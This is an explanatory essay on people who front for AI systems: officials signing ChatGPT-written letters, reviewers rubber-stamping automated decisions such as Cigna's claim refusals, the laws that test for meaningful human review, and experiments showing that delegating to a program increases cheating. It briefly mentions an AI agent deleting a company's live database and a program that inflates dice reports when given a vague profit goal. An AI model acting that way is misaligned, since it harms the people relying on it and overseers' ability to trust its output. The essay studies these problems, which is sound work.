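# Human fronts for AI systems: who decides, who signs and who answers

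## What does it mean for a person to front for an AI system?

A human front for an AI system is a person who appears as the author, decision-maker or actor when the system made most of the choices. The person might sign a letter that a language model composed, approve a list of dismissals that a scoring program drew up, or run an errand for a program that hired them online. People have long fronted for other people, but nobody can fine, sack or shame an AI system, so if the visible person does not answer for a decision, perhaps nobody will.

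### One letter, four roles

In the spring of 2025 Cassie Franklin, the mayor of Everett, Washington, sent a letter urging her congressman, Rick Larsen, to co-sponsor a bill that would have made it easier for cities to buy drones for their police. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, compared the letter with chat logs the city had released and found that ChatGPT had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt by a member of Franklin's administration. The letter carried no label, although Everett's IT department had told staff the previous July to label AI material that went out for public policy purposes. Franklin could not remember whether anyone had told her where the text came from, and said she was "quite comfortable" with her staff using the tool.

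When one person thinks up, writes and signs a letter, that person chooses what it says, can stop it, gets the credit and must answer for it. In Everett these four roles were divided. A staff member and ChatGPT shared the choosing. The staff member asked for the letter and presumably set its aim. Three sentences leave room for a position and perhaps a reason or two, so ChatGPT probably supplied most of the argument as well as the wording. The staff member could have stopped the letter, and Franklin could have declined to send it. Franklin and her city would have gotten the credit if Larsen had signed on, but by late August he had not. Franklin had to answer for the letter when a reporter asked about it.

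She was a front for the text but probably not for the policy, since somebody in her administration seems to have settled on the drone bill before ChatGPT was involved. It helps to ask about each choice separately, because a machine that writes the words may not have picked the outcome. KNKX (2026) reported that an employee in nearby Bellingham used ChatGPT to write the requirements for a city contract. The same employee had uploaded a draft email saying that they already knew which vendor was best qualified, so the preference apparently came from a person.

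The AI's share of the text also varies widely. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, signed a letter supporting a grant application, and about half of the letter's sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. Lund told Sanford that she reads such drafts from top to bottom and that the result feels like "my word". On video, Franklin's speech only vaguely resembles the draft ChatGPT wrote for it. At some point in this range the word "front" stops being useful, but there is no sharp cutoff.

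In these cases, ChatGPT answered a request and stopped. An AI agent is given a goal, then chooses its own steps and carries them out by sending messages, running code or placing orders, without a person prompting each one. Engineers call this autonomy. Philosophers since Kant have used the same word for the ability to set moral principles for oneself. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn against confusing the two meanings, since no current system has moral autonomy. A person who fronts for an agent may see only the goal and the result, though the agent may have made many choices in between.

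### Control on paper and control in fact

Nominal control is formal authority over a decision, whether or not the person uses it or could use it. Effective control is the ability to understand the decision and change it in time, which takes information, hours and authority. Franklin had both over the content of her letter, even if she used neither, because a mayor can read a letter in a few minutes and refuse to send it. But she may not have known that a machine had written it.

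In a much larger case, the official nominally in control had very little real control. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US federal agency that funds humanities research, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Congress had given authority over the agency's grants to its chairperson, advised by a council. The acting chairperson signed the termination notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, but staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion and mark them for termination. The acting chairperson objected that many of the rationales misdescribed the grants. DOGE overruled him, and he wrote back that "it's your decision", according to the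 Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the terminations. In that lawsuit, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that he told his staff a day later that DOGE had written the letters and that he did not know how many grants they covered. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) concluded that DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority that no statute gave them.

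The acting chair was fronting mostly for other people. ChatGPT stood a further step back, sorting grants for them.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It overlaps with legal liability and moral responsibility, which are easily confused. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. Moral responsibility means that it is fair to blame them. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, discusses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that separates the two. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, but his employer, who took no part in the wreck, is legally liable and has to pay for the lives and property lost.

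Rubel and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they had a duty in the matter, their action is a key part of why it happened, and they had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information. The last condition is especially important for human fronts, because a reviewer who could not have known that a recommendation was faulty may escape moral blame. Someone may still be legally liable, depending on the liability rules.

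These terms distinguish three arrangements that people often confuse. A person can conceal the machine's involvement, take the blame for what it does, or use it to avoid responsibility.

### Hiding the machine

Franklin's letter is an example of this, and people have long fronted for other people in similar ways. Ghostwriters produce memoirs for celebrities, and politicians read out speeches written by their staff. In company law, a nominee director sits on a board and signs its papers while somebody else gives the instructions. Gillespie and Corti (2016) observe in *The Body That Speaks* that a prepared speech cannot adapt to a live two-way conversation, so an audience that can ask questions has some chance of finding out what the speaker understands.

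In the late 1970s, the social psychologist Stanley Milgram, better known for his obedience experiments, had a person wear a hidden earpiece and repeat, almost instantly, whatever someone in another room said. He called the pair a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play woos a woman through a better-looking man. Milgram supplied the words for children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Gillespie and Corti later had a 12-year-old boy speak for a 37-year-old professor, and the professor for the boy, in front of small groups of interviewers. The interviewers still believed they were talking to one independent person.

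The same two psychologists then replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and named the result an "echoborg". In the most relevant experiment in *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015), 41 participants each talked for ten minutes with what they believed was another volunteer. A chatbot supplied every reply. Twenty-one participants read the replies on a screen, and 14 of them said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot. The other 20 sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies aloud, and only three of them said the same.

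The rest could still tell that something was off, but they looked for a human explanation. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that the woman was acting or giving scripted answers, and some thought the study was about shyness or disability. Comfort was also lower in this group, at 3.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 5.5 for the people reading a screen.

A human speaker was much less effective at hiding a chatbot once people had a reason to look for one. In another of the experiments, participants knew that one of two speakers was voicing a chatbot, and 18 of 20 correctly identified the speaker whose words came from a real person. A front may work mainly by keeping people from wondering whether the words come from a machine.

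These samples are small, and volunteers in a psychology laboratory partly expect to be tricked. The chatbots dated from 2015 and were weak, and their replies reached the listener about four to six seconds late. Current language models hold a conversation far better, which would remove much of the oddness that made people suspect an act. Fewer people would probably be suspicious today, though that is a guess until somebody reruns the experiment.

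### Taking the blame for the machine

In the second arrangement, everybody knows the machine is there but misjudges how much the person next to it could do. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

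In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. They knew the plant was malfunctioning but, in Elish's judgement, had too little information or authority to fix it.

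Elish finds the same thing in the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving.

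The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and the safety driver was looking down, but Elish argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, which is enough to show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer's software, partly because months of inquiry had come before the headlines. Workers who approve a machine's recommendations all day, often with hardly a glance, look much more like the operators at Three Mile Island.

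### Hiding behind the machine

People can also say that the system made the decision. The US government made a version of this argument in the humanities case, saying there was no constitutional problem because any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The judge rejected this. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* quotes her as writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

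That reasoning seems right, and it also applies to more capable systems. Medsker and Virmani give the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database. Saying "the system decided" leaves out the people who defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

Still, the excuse is not always dishonest, as two older ideas show. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands". As Elish summarises it, so many programmers, managers and executives contribute to a computer system that it is hard to identify the key individuals when it fails. Responsibility exists in such a case, but many people share it. Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in 2004, which Rubel and colleagues discuss. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it runs, so its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. If it then causes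 harm, there may be a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. One of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

Rubel and colleagues reply that this considers too narrow a range of events. Even if nobody could have foreseen that particular collision, suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. The manufacturer would owe an account of that decision, and calling the machine unpredictable would be a way to avoid giving one. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true gaps exist. There is no sign of one in Everett or at the humanities agency, where people picked the tool, gave it the task and could read its output.

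### When accountability gets lost

Accountability laundering means arranging a decision so that whoever shaped it does not have to answer for it. Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for a stricter notion, "agency laundering". Someone must be morally responsible for a matter, bring in another person, process or machine that helps cause the outcome, and credit that helper with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This must obscure how much of the outcome was the first person's doing, and as a result they must fail to account for it properly.

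In their example, which involves no computer, a department chair wants to abolish a subfield and has the power to do so, but would like to avoid a row. She hands the question to a committee of people she knows agree with her, and when colleagues complain, she tells them that the committee decided. In a second version, any committee the department could form would vote the same way, and the chair delegates because she believes in departmental democracy. The outcome and the paperwork could be identical, but the second chair has laundered nothing, because the delegation was her real decision and she can be open about it.

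Hiding behind the machine fits the five conditions best. The Houston school district, which Rubel and colleagues also discuss, dismissed teachers partly on scores from a proprietary program. Teachers could not audit the scores, and the district would not correct an individual score because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everybody. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of student progress, which is different from how well a given teacher teaches. A moral crumple zone counts as laundering only if someone set it up or exploits it. If it comes about by accident, which Elish allows, it is just misplaced blame.

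Cases where the AI's involvement is hidden are harder to classify. Franklin's reader did not know ChatGPT was involved, so she was not presenting it as neutral, and when the question came she responded to it herself. The letter misled its reader about where the argument came from, but it did not shield anyone from having to answer for it. The case would be different if she had signed to keep a staff member or a vendor out of view.

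A criminal case from Wisconsin shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person is making a decision or fronting for a system. A judge sentencing Eric Loomis cited a risk score from a program called COMPAS and other reasons of his own. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because those other reasons supported it, and it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues count the ruling as a way of avoiding laundering, because the judge has to take responsibility for the decision. They also concede that he may have formed his reasons after seeing the score. If so, he was fronting for COMPAS, and his written reasons alone would not reveal it.

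A front is harmless when the person had real power to change the outcome, will explain it as their own, and does not mislead anyone who has a stake in how it came about. An openly supervised assistant meets these conditions. The software drafts, the official checks and corrects, and the recipient can find out that the work was done this way. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, set similar conditions for public offices, including clear human lines of accountability and staff who can verify that the system works. They argue that when responsibility is lost in an office that uses AI, the loss results from how people designed the system and the office, and is not an inevitable effect of AI.

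Even a well-supervised front can leave someone feeling cheated. A Bellingham resident named Garcia emailed the city to complain about snowplows, and a city official put her email into ChatGPT to get a reply. Mayor Lund defended the practice in OPB's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), saying that staff treat the output as a starting point and still apply critical thinking. That may well be true, and someone at the city could then answer for the reply. But after reporters showed Garcia the chat log, she objected that she "was totally dismissed."

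## When does human review amount to human control?

Bellingham's mayor defended her staff's use of ChatGPT by saying that they still think critically about what it writes. Banks, insurers and welfare offices use computers for much more serious decisions, and similarly promise that a person checks the computer's proposal before it takes effect. This check amounts to control if the reviewer can recognise a wrong proposal and stop it in time. The presence of a reviewer is little evidence of that, but an organisation can measure how often its reviewers do this.

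Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI system's work and intervening when there is reason to, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. A person at a screen is enough for monitoring, but intervening depends on what that person knows, how much time they have, what they are allowed to do, and what happens to them if they object.

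### At the review desk

An office that decides applications for loans or benefits may use a program to read each one and propose an outcome. The program's proposal may also determine which cases a person sees, because the office might send only the refusals to a reviewer. Nobody would then check the applications the program wrongly granted. To control the program's part in the decision, the reviewer needs to know where it tends to go wrong. A reviewer who knows that it misreads the income of self-employed people can check for that error, but an overall accuracy figure of 98% doesn't show where to look.

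The reviewer opens a summary with a score, a recommendation and perhaps some reasons. If the program that made the recommendation also wrote the summary, any document it overlooked will be missing from the summary too. The reviewer therefore needs a source of information other than the program, such as the original file or a call to the applicant. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when working through them is easier than doing the task unaided and the reviewer has an incentive to check.

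A reviewer who needs five minutes but gets thirty seconds has to skip something, probably the original file, because that takes the longest to read.

Finally, the reviewer approves or objects. A reviewer who can only send a note to a manager does not control the outcome. Even a reviewer with full authority may be discouraged from objecting. Approval may take one click, while an objection has to be written up and explained. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the US health insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. By Day's account, her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes, told her to work faster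 and threatened to fire her. Those errors came from human colleagues, but a reviewer who catches a machine's errors can face the same pressure.

A reviewer can have the knowledge, time, authority and incentive to disagree with a machine and still accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but left much of it.

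Habit seems to make this worse. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time, which made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. He also thinks productivity targets in offices make it rational for individuals to defer to the system, since questioning it takes time and rarely brings any benefit.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 decisions

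Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors, and a careful review takes five minutes. One reviewer working eight hours without a break can check 96 cases, which would contain about 1.9 errors if chosen at random. If the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, which is generous given the mammography results, the review stops about 1.5. The other 18 or 19 go out, even though the office can truthfully say it has human review.

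Reading everything would take 5,000 minutes, the work of more than ten full-time reviewers, and would stop 16 of the 20 errors. One person who had to approve all 1,000 cases in a day would have 28.8 seconds for each. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* traces the problem to the fact that one more machine decision costs very little, while answering for it takes somebody's attention. The essay suggests asking which checks would grow if use of the system grew a hundredfold. At that scale, the office would need about 1,040 reviewers to read everything.

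Reviewers also introduce errors. If the full team wrongly reverses 1% of the 980 correct decisions, it adds about 10 errors while removing 16. At just over 1.6%, it would do as much harm as good if both kinds of error were equally bad, but often they aren't. Refusing a valid medical claim, for example, may be much worse than paying an invalid one. For Gaube and colleagues, the most demanding standard for oversight is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

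Choosing better cases to review is cheaper than hiring more reviewers. If half of the day's errors fall among the 96 cases that look most doubtful, the same reviewer who checks them stops eight errors instead of 1.5. But somebody has to be able to tell which cases are doubtful, and the reviewer might never see the program's most confident mistakes.

### What an override rate leaves open

An office's override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers reverse. A low rate can mean that the program makes few errors or that reviewers miss most of them. Leaving false alarms aside, the override rate is the program's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, so an office can't work out either one from the override rate alone. Suppose reviewers look at all 1,000 cases and reverse four. The program may have made five errors, of which reviewers caught 80%, or 20 errors, of which they caught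 20%. The override rate is 0.4% either way, but one error gets through in the first scenario and 16 in the second.

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. Someone places known mistakes among the real cases without telling the reviewers which ones, then counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long done this with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. If the office's reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%, and an override rate of 0.4% then implies that the program errs in roughly 0.5% of cases. If they catch only 10, the same override rate implies an error rate of roughly 2%.

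Testing reviewers with planted errors is hard to do well. A sample of 50 is small, so catching 40 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the program's subtle mistakes look like, and the office has to withdraw them before they affect a real person.

Planting too many errors also changes how people search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with errors in a tenth of the items could therefore overstate how well reviewers do when they normally see one error in fifty. Planting two errors a day would keep errors rare, but one reviewer would then take five weeks to see 50 planted errors.

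I would still put more weight on a rough catch rate than on an exact override rate. Spatola similarly proposes that agencies test whether users can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Day's former employer, Cigna, also ran a review system in which doctors spent almost no time on each case. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). It checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular conditions and flagged those that did not match. The company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

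The figures are at least consistent with each other. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so doctors may not have looked at each claim for even that long.

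Cigna's doctors had medical training and the formal authority to decide, but ProPublica reported that they did not see the patient's file. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims routed for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Every month, the company sent its medical directors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law.

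These refusals were worthwhile for Cigna because they were signed almost instantly, without careful review. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that small claims used to cost more to examine than to pay. Former executives estimated that refusing a claim the traditional way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. The traditional process could easily have cost more than that.

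Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. If patients whose claims it wrongly refused appeal no more often than others, appeals would correct at most one of the 20 errors in the earlier example.

Cigna rejects this account. In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, that most patients pay nothing extra, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) repeated the last point in its formal answer to a lawsuit over the system. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other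 basic information before signing.

A matching list is very different from a language model, but the difference matters little when a doctor signs what a program has selected. Cigna's better argument is that its doctors were applying a written coverage policy, which left little to judge. If the policy settles every case, a quick signature does no harm, but the doctor's review also adds nothing. Yet according to the patients who sued, Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

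They filed the lawsuit in July 2023. Cigna replied that it was keeping the promise because doctors were the ones using the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even provide oversight.

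At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna had done any of this. He also threw out the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because the evidence showed that their claims had not gone through it.

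Two claims survived. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties as the administrator of employee benefit plans. The other relies on a California law under which only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gave a trial date of 30 November 2027, and both sides were still gathering evidence. The judge had not yet ruled on whether PxDx was lawful.

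### When the machine narrows the choice

An experiment suggests how people are affected when they can only accept or refuse what a system has selected. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had up to seven seconds to pick a response. The screen always listed six responses, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, which left different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject them all.

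The right response was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every response led to a crash, and participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for it.

People with a single option felt clearly less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Accuracy, the share of decisions in the first nine flights that avoided a crash, was also higher in the one-option group than in any other, as one would expect when the only working button is the right one. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not detectably improve accuracy, perhaps because the system was removing responses that people would have rejected anyway.

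In this experiment, the machine's help improved the results only when it left the person nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human overseer makes sense in such a case. They also warn of "pseudo-choices", such as a useless second option that a designer could leave on the screen to make the reviewer's role look real. Rejecting everything was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

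The participants were online volunteers, and no real drone was at stake. Until the last flight, the system never hid the right answer, so the study measures how a restricted choice affects people, not how well they catch a machine's errors. But it gives a reason to distrust reviewers' own sense of being in charge, because people with two options felt as responsible as those with six, although the machine had already ruled out four.

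### Legal tests for token involvement

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff, who may then end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

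None of the main legal tests goes that far, but they do try to separate real involvement from token involvement. Suppose the office with 1,000 decisions handles loan applications and has one reviewer, who can either read 96 files properly or approve all 1,000 in batches. The tests give different results for this office.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human step. The person involved needs the authority and competence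 to change the decision. On that reading, the 96 applicants whose files the reviewer read got a human decision, but the other 904 didn't. If the reviewer approves applications in batches, probably none of the applicants got a human decision.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule would not cover the agency, which had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In the example, an outside firm that scores the applications could not avoid the rule just because the office has a reviewer.

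Strong reliance may be hard to prove, though. A careful reviewer of a program that is right 98% of the time will agree with it about 98% of the time, and a reviewer who never opens a file will agree even more often. A court that looked only at how often lenders follow the score would struggle to tell these reviewers apart, as would a manager looking at the override rate. Logs of which files the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, and a seeded-error test would be better still.

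The UK has now put the same idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Approving decisions in batches would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can further define what counts as meaningful involvement.

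But the Act also permits most solely automated decisions, as long as they do not rely on especially sensitive data and the firm tells people about them, hears their objections and provides human intervention on request. A British lender could therefore admit that all 1,000 decisions are automatic and assign its reviewer to complaints. It would then have much less reason to pretend that a human makes the decisions. But human review would depend on people complaining, and Cigna's 5% estimate suggests that few would.

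California's privacy regulator sets more detailed conditions for human review. Its rules cover automated decisions in areas such as credit, housing, employment and health care, and businesses already using the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. A decision falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The 96 careful reviews meet these conditions, but batch approval does not, because the reviewer analyses nothing. The office would have to explain the technology to the remaining applicants beforehand and, as a rule, offer them either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The conditions require knowledge and authority and, by implication, time. They do not address the reviewer's incentive to object, and a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss most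 of the errors.

The EU's AI Act divides the duties between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market, and deployers, which use the system under their own authority. Here a software company would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

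An office with one trained reviewer and a working override button would formally meet most of these requirements while still sending out 18 errors a day. The Act sets no minimum review time per case and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, or that one person reviewing 1,000 decisions lacks the necessary support, and I think that would be the better reading. A court may not consider the question for some time. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

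### The case for keeping reviewers

With a record like this, an office could drop the reviewer, publish the program's error rate and spend the savings on better software. That is sensible for some decisions, such as those where mistakes are easy to reverse and the program is more accurate than people, so a reviewer may well add more errors than they remove.

But this arithmetic includes only the errors that reviewers stop on the spot, so it understates their value. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and change the system. A reviewer who stops 1.5 errors a day finds about 30 in a month. If half of them share a cause, such as the misread income of self-employed applicants, the office can fix the program and prevent the same error in the cases that nobody reads. This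 works only if someone records the errors and someone with authority over the program acts on the record.

People can also notice when a program has applied a rule correctly to a case the rule does not suit. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in one of the PxDx refusals that ProPublica traced. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A doctor was nominally responsible at all three stages, but the one who decided correctly had read the record and did not work for Cigna. The process took seven months and unusual persistence from the patient, but without a human reviewer at the end, his only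 remedy would have been a lawsuit.

Case-by-case review may not work for AI agents, which take many small steps without asking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, booking meetings and declining requests. If she approves every action, she gains little from having the agent. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened. An agent that trades on a financial market would leave her even less time.

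Baum and colleagues want to move much of the control to before and after the agent acts. The research leader would write down the rules the agent must follow and the matters it must bring to her, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. They hold that she must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

This could be effective control, and for fast systems it may be the only kind available. It could also become rubber-stamping on a larger scale if she approves a page of rules she does not understand and skims the logs afterwards. Seeded errors would help distinguish the two here too. Someone could send the agent a message it should pass on to her and see whether it does, or put a breach of the rules in the logs and see whether she finds it.

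## Does acting through an AI change how people behave and whom others blame?

Handing work to an agent might change how the research leader behaves, because she might accept results from methods she would never use herself. It might also change how others judge her if the agent does something dishonest. Either effect could occur without the other, and researchers have measured them in different experiments.

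Two older ideas suggest why delegating might matter. Moral distance is the gap between a person and a wrong they bring about, which widens when somebody or something else carries it out. Plausible deniability is the ability to deny having wanted the wrong, because nothing the person said clearly asked for it. Both can arise when the delegate is human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people chose someone to decide how much money to give away on their behalf. They tended to choose whoever would give the least, and donations fell.

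### Cheating at dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees ten die rolls on a screen and reports each one, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six. Nobody checks the report before paying. Everyone in the experiment saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported truthfully, whereas reporting ten sixes would have earned 60 cents.

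In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the US to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
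| Examples | Chose one of three sets of reports to train the program: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
| Vague goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, those offered the program could instead report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. So the effect does not depend on forcing people to delegate.

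Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". With the dial, they only have to set a vague goal of profit, and the program misreports the rolls without being told to.

### Other explanations

Some participants may have misunderstood the program, but most people in a separate group who were shown the example sets correctly predicted what a program trained on each would do. The result also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

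The number of ways to cheat may also have affected the results. Only one of the seven dial settings counts as honest, so people choosing at random would be honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. But the number of options can't fully explain the results. With six possible rolls and six possible reports for each, there are 46,656 sets of explicit rules. Only one is honest, and about three-quarters of participants still chose it.

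Choosing the middle of the dial is harder to interpret. Some people may have seen it as a sensible compromise between accuracy and profit, not as a request to lie. Others may have wanted the program to lie and been glad not to have to ask it to. Only the second group was using deniability, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. An employer might care about the difference, but the program inflates the reports either way.

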